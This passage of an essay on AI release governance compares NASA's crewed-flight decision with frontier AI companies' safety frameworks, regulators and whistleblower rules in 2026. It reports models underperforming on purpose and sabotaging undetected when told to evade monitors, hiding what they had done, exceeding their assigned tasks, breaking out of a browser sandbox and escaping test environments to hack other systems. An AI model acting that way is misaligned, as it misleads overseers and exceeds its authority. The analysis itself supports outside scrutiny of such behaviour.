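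Critics still had reasonable objections. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields for two decades, criticized NASA for not first flying the new path without a crew, Scientific American reported. The steeper path also cut the distance that Orion could fly after re-entry from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left fewer places to land in bad weather.

In January 2026, Isaacman invited Camarda and another sceptic, Danny Olivas, to question the engineers. Olivas changed his mind and said he would fly. But the launch was as little as four weeks away, and Isaacman had announced at the start of the meeting that he accepted the plan, so the critics had little chance of changing the decision. The meeting should have taken place in 2024, while NASA was still choosing between the alternatives.

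### The AI companies' own gates

AI companies have written gates for their most powerful models. Delaney and colleagues cited these three frameworks in April 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) |
| What triggers safeguards | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Several ability thresholds, including the opportunity for serious sabotage | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research |
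| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body, which reviews a written case for safety |
| How it can relax | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic recommends some measures for the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone | Google may make some measures depend on whether other developers adopt them |

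OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall danger and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic went further in 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped an earlier promise to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

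These clauses have some logic, because withholding a dangerous ability at one company prevents little harm if criminals can already get it from another. But each company can make this argument about the others, as in the model of a race in which both sides choose to be hasty. The clauses could also lead to what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, because an industry that measures each release against the last one can move far from its original standard through small steps.

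None of the frameworks lets anyone outside the company block a release. The board comes closest to an outside check because it can overrule the chief executive. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and that the trust's members may not directly hold the company's stock. But directors depend on staff to tell them what the tests found.

### What the companies decided in 2026

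In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI treated this possible danger as a reason to hold the model back, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It now judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released Astra two days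 later.

OpenAI published some evidence for that judgement:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help that used tricks to get round its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
- In a simulation based on the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its safeguards were off. Astra never did.
- Monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised.
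- Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

The refusal rate means that about one such request in twelve got past the model, so the other layers had to catch it. One of those layers, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage.

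OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely to break the rules anyway. That is reasonable, but Astra's good behaviour doesn't excuse weak monitoring, which is there in case the company has misjudged the model. Good behaviour in tests can't show how well the monitors would work in that case.

The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and held back larger runs until it had set stricter requirements. But it wrote those requirements that summer, while preparing to release the model, and judged for itself whether it had met them. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) supported the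 Critical rating about three months after Astra's release.

Stronger safeguards also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's monitors might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with hacking. This is a nuisance for someone writing a report, but a hospital or power company that builds Astra into an essential process needs a plan for a task that stops halfway through.

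On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the eve of its annual developer conference. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had planned to release the model in October. In tests, it had concealed what it had and hadn't done, and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved in some areas but fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

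OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any outsider had been hurt. Users probably lost little, because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Jain described the company's bar for release as "extremely high", but outsiders can't check this without knowing the pass mark. Kate Devlin of King's College London objected that companies rather than regulators still decide what is safe (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*).

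OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, again with a Critical rating. In the UK institute's tests, with safeguards off and no active defenders, the model took over a simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Early outside evidence on the behaviour that had stopped GPT-6.1 was encouraging. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model it tested. This is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the problem, but 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what users will ask an agent to do.

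Anthropic had made a stricter choice in April. After using Claude Mythos Preview internally since late February, it gave the model only to a small set of partners working on cybersecurity. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic did not plan a general release because the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws could speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Meanwhile, the partners could repair some of those flaws. Anthropic wrote in its technical report on the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

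The two most cautious decisions of the year, on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, therefore seem to have depended more on executives' judgement than on the published ability thresholds. Executives can notice dangers that the rules don't cover. But if a company holds back a model by choice rather than under a rule, it can release the next one without having to explain a waiver.

### Employees who object

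Most AI safety staff lack the job protection that a technical authority at NASA has. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they believed OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators.

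Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave only one reason, the way Korbak communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni denied sharing any company secrets. Wang wrote that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. Wang said that he or she had once needed this access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied retaliating. It said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. It also said it agreed with their recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

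The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and both sides could be partly right, since someone can mishandle information while raising a serious concern. Whoever is right, cautious staff will stop talking to outsiders if they don't know which conversations are allowed. OpenAI could reduce that damage by giving specific written reasons to each of the three, who could then publish or challenge them.

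The dismissals also came amid wider disagreement. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarises an Axios report, based on more than 20 interviews, that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were split over how fast to develop their models.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected whistleblowers who are employed to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

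If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. The act protects reports to the authorities, to managers and to colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells the state's attorney general, even though METR is more likely to understand the danger.

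SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Delaney and colleagues point out that the act sets no minimum standard for what the framework must contain. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the act's definitions of such an incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face met none of these definitions, in which case the act would not require it to report one of the year's clearest warnings.

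### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors can look for hazards without risking their careers at the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, in METR's view, investigators of a serious incident need to be able to run the models involved, read complete records of their work, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. METR had already recorded 44 cases at the largest companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

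Two companies have since moved some way towards this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements that set the scope of assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

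Some limits on what a report publishes are reasonable, since explaining how to get round a safeguard could help attackers. A delay in publishing matters more if it lasts past the release date, because the public would then learn of a danger only after the decision to release. The agreed scope of an investigation can matter even more, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, which left out the company's safeguards.

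The assessors can find a hazard and publish it, but they can't stop a release. A company could take a useful next step by promising not to release a model until the assessors have reported to its board, and to answer any objection in writing. The company would still make the decision, but its directors would hear the warning from someone not working to the release schedule.

### What governments can require

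Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes these powers. The Commission does not approve each model in advance, so its role is closer to that of an inspector who can shut a factory than to that of NASA's technical authorities.

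Its first big test may concern internal testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Delaney and colleagues found the Act unclear on internal use. But the EU's code of practice, which many developers have signed, defines "use" to include use by the developer, and calls for reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days.

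A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, until December 2027, so hospitals will wait longer for protection.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In practice, the arrangement has been less voluntary than the order describes. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

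The US government can stop a release, which no assessor can do. But it has not published the conditions a model must meet, and The Information reported in November that the government was refusing to disclose information about the arrangement. A developer can't prepare to meet conditions it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or for another reason.

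### What operators should check

The operator of a critical system can also decline to switch the product on. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and power lines.

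The agencies advise operators to ask first whether they need AI for the job, since an older method may do it more predictably. They also advise operators to find out which of their suppliers' products contain AI, where their data goes and whether they can turn the AI features off. Operators should then, on the agencies' advice, test the system away from live equipment and design the connection so that data can flow out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access.

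A person should remain responsible for decisions that affect safety, and the agencies consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making them. Operators also need a safe way to carry on when the AI fails. That depends partly on having staff who can do the system's work by hand, which people may forget how to do after relying on it for years.

The same questions apply to a hospital's triage tool, even though it doesn't control a valve. A nurse should decide who can wait, using the tool's ranking as advice. Staff should practise sorting patients without the tool, and the senior nurse on duty should be able to switch it off at night without asking anyone. The contract should require the software company to give notice before it changes the underlying language model, so that the hospital can rerun the 300 old cases before the new version ranks a patient.
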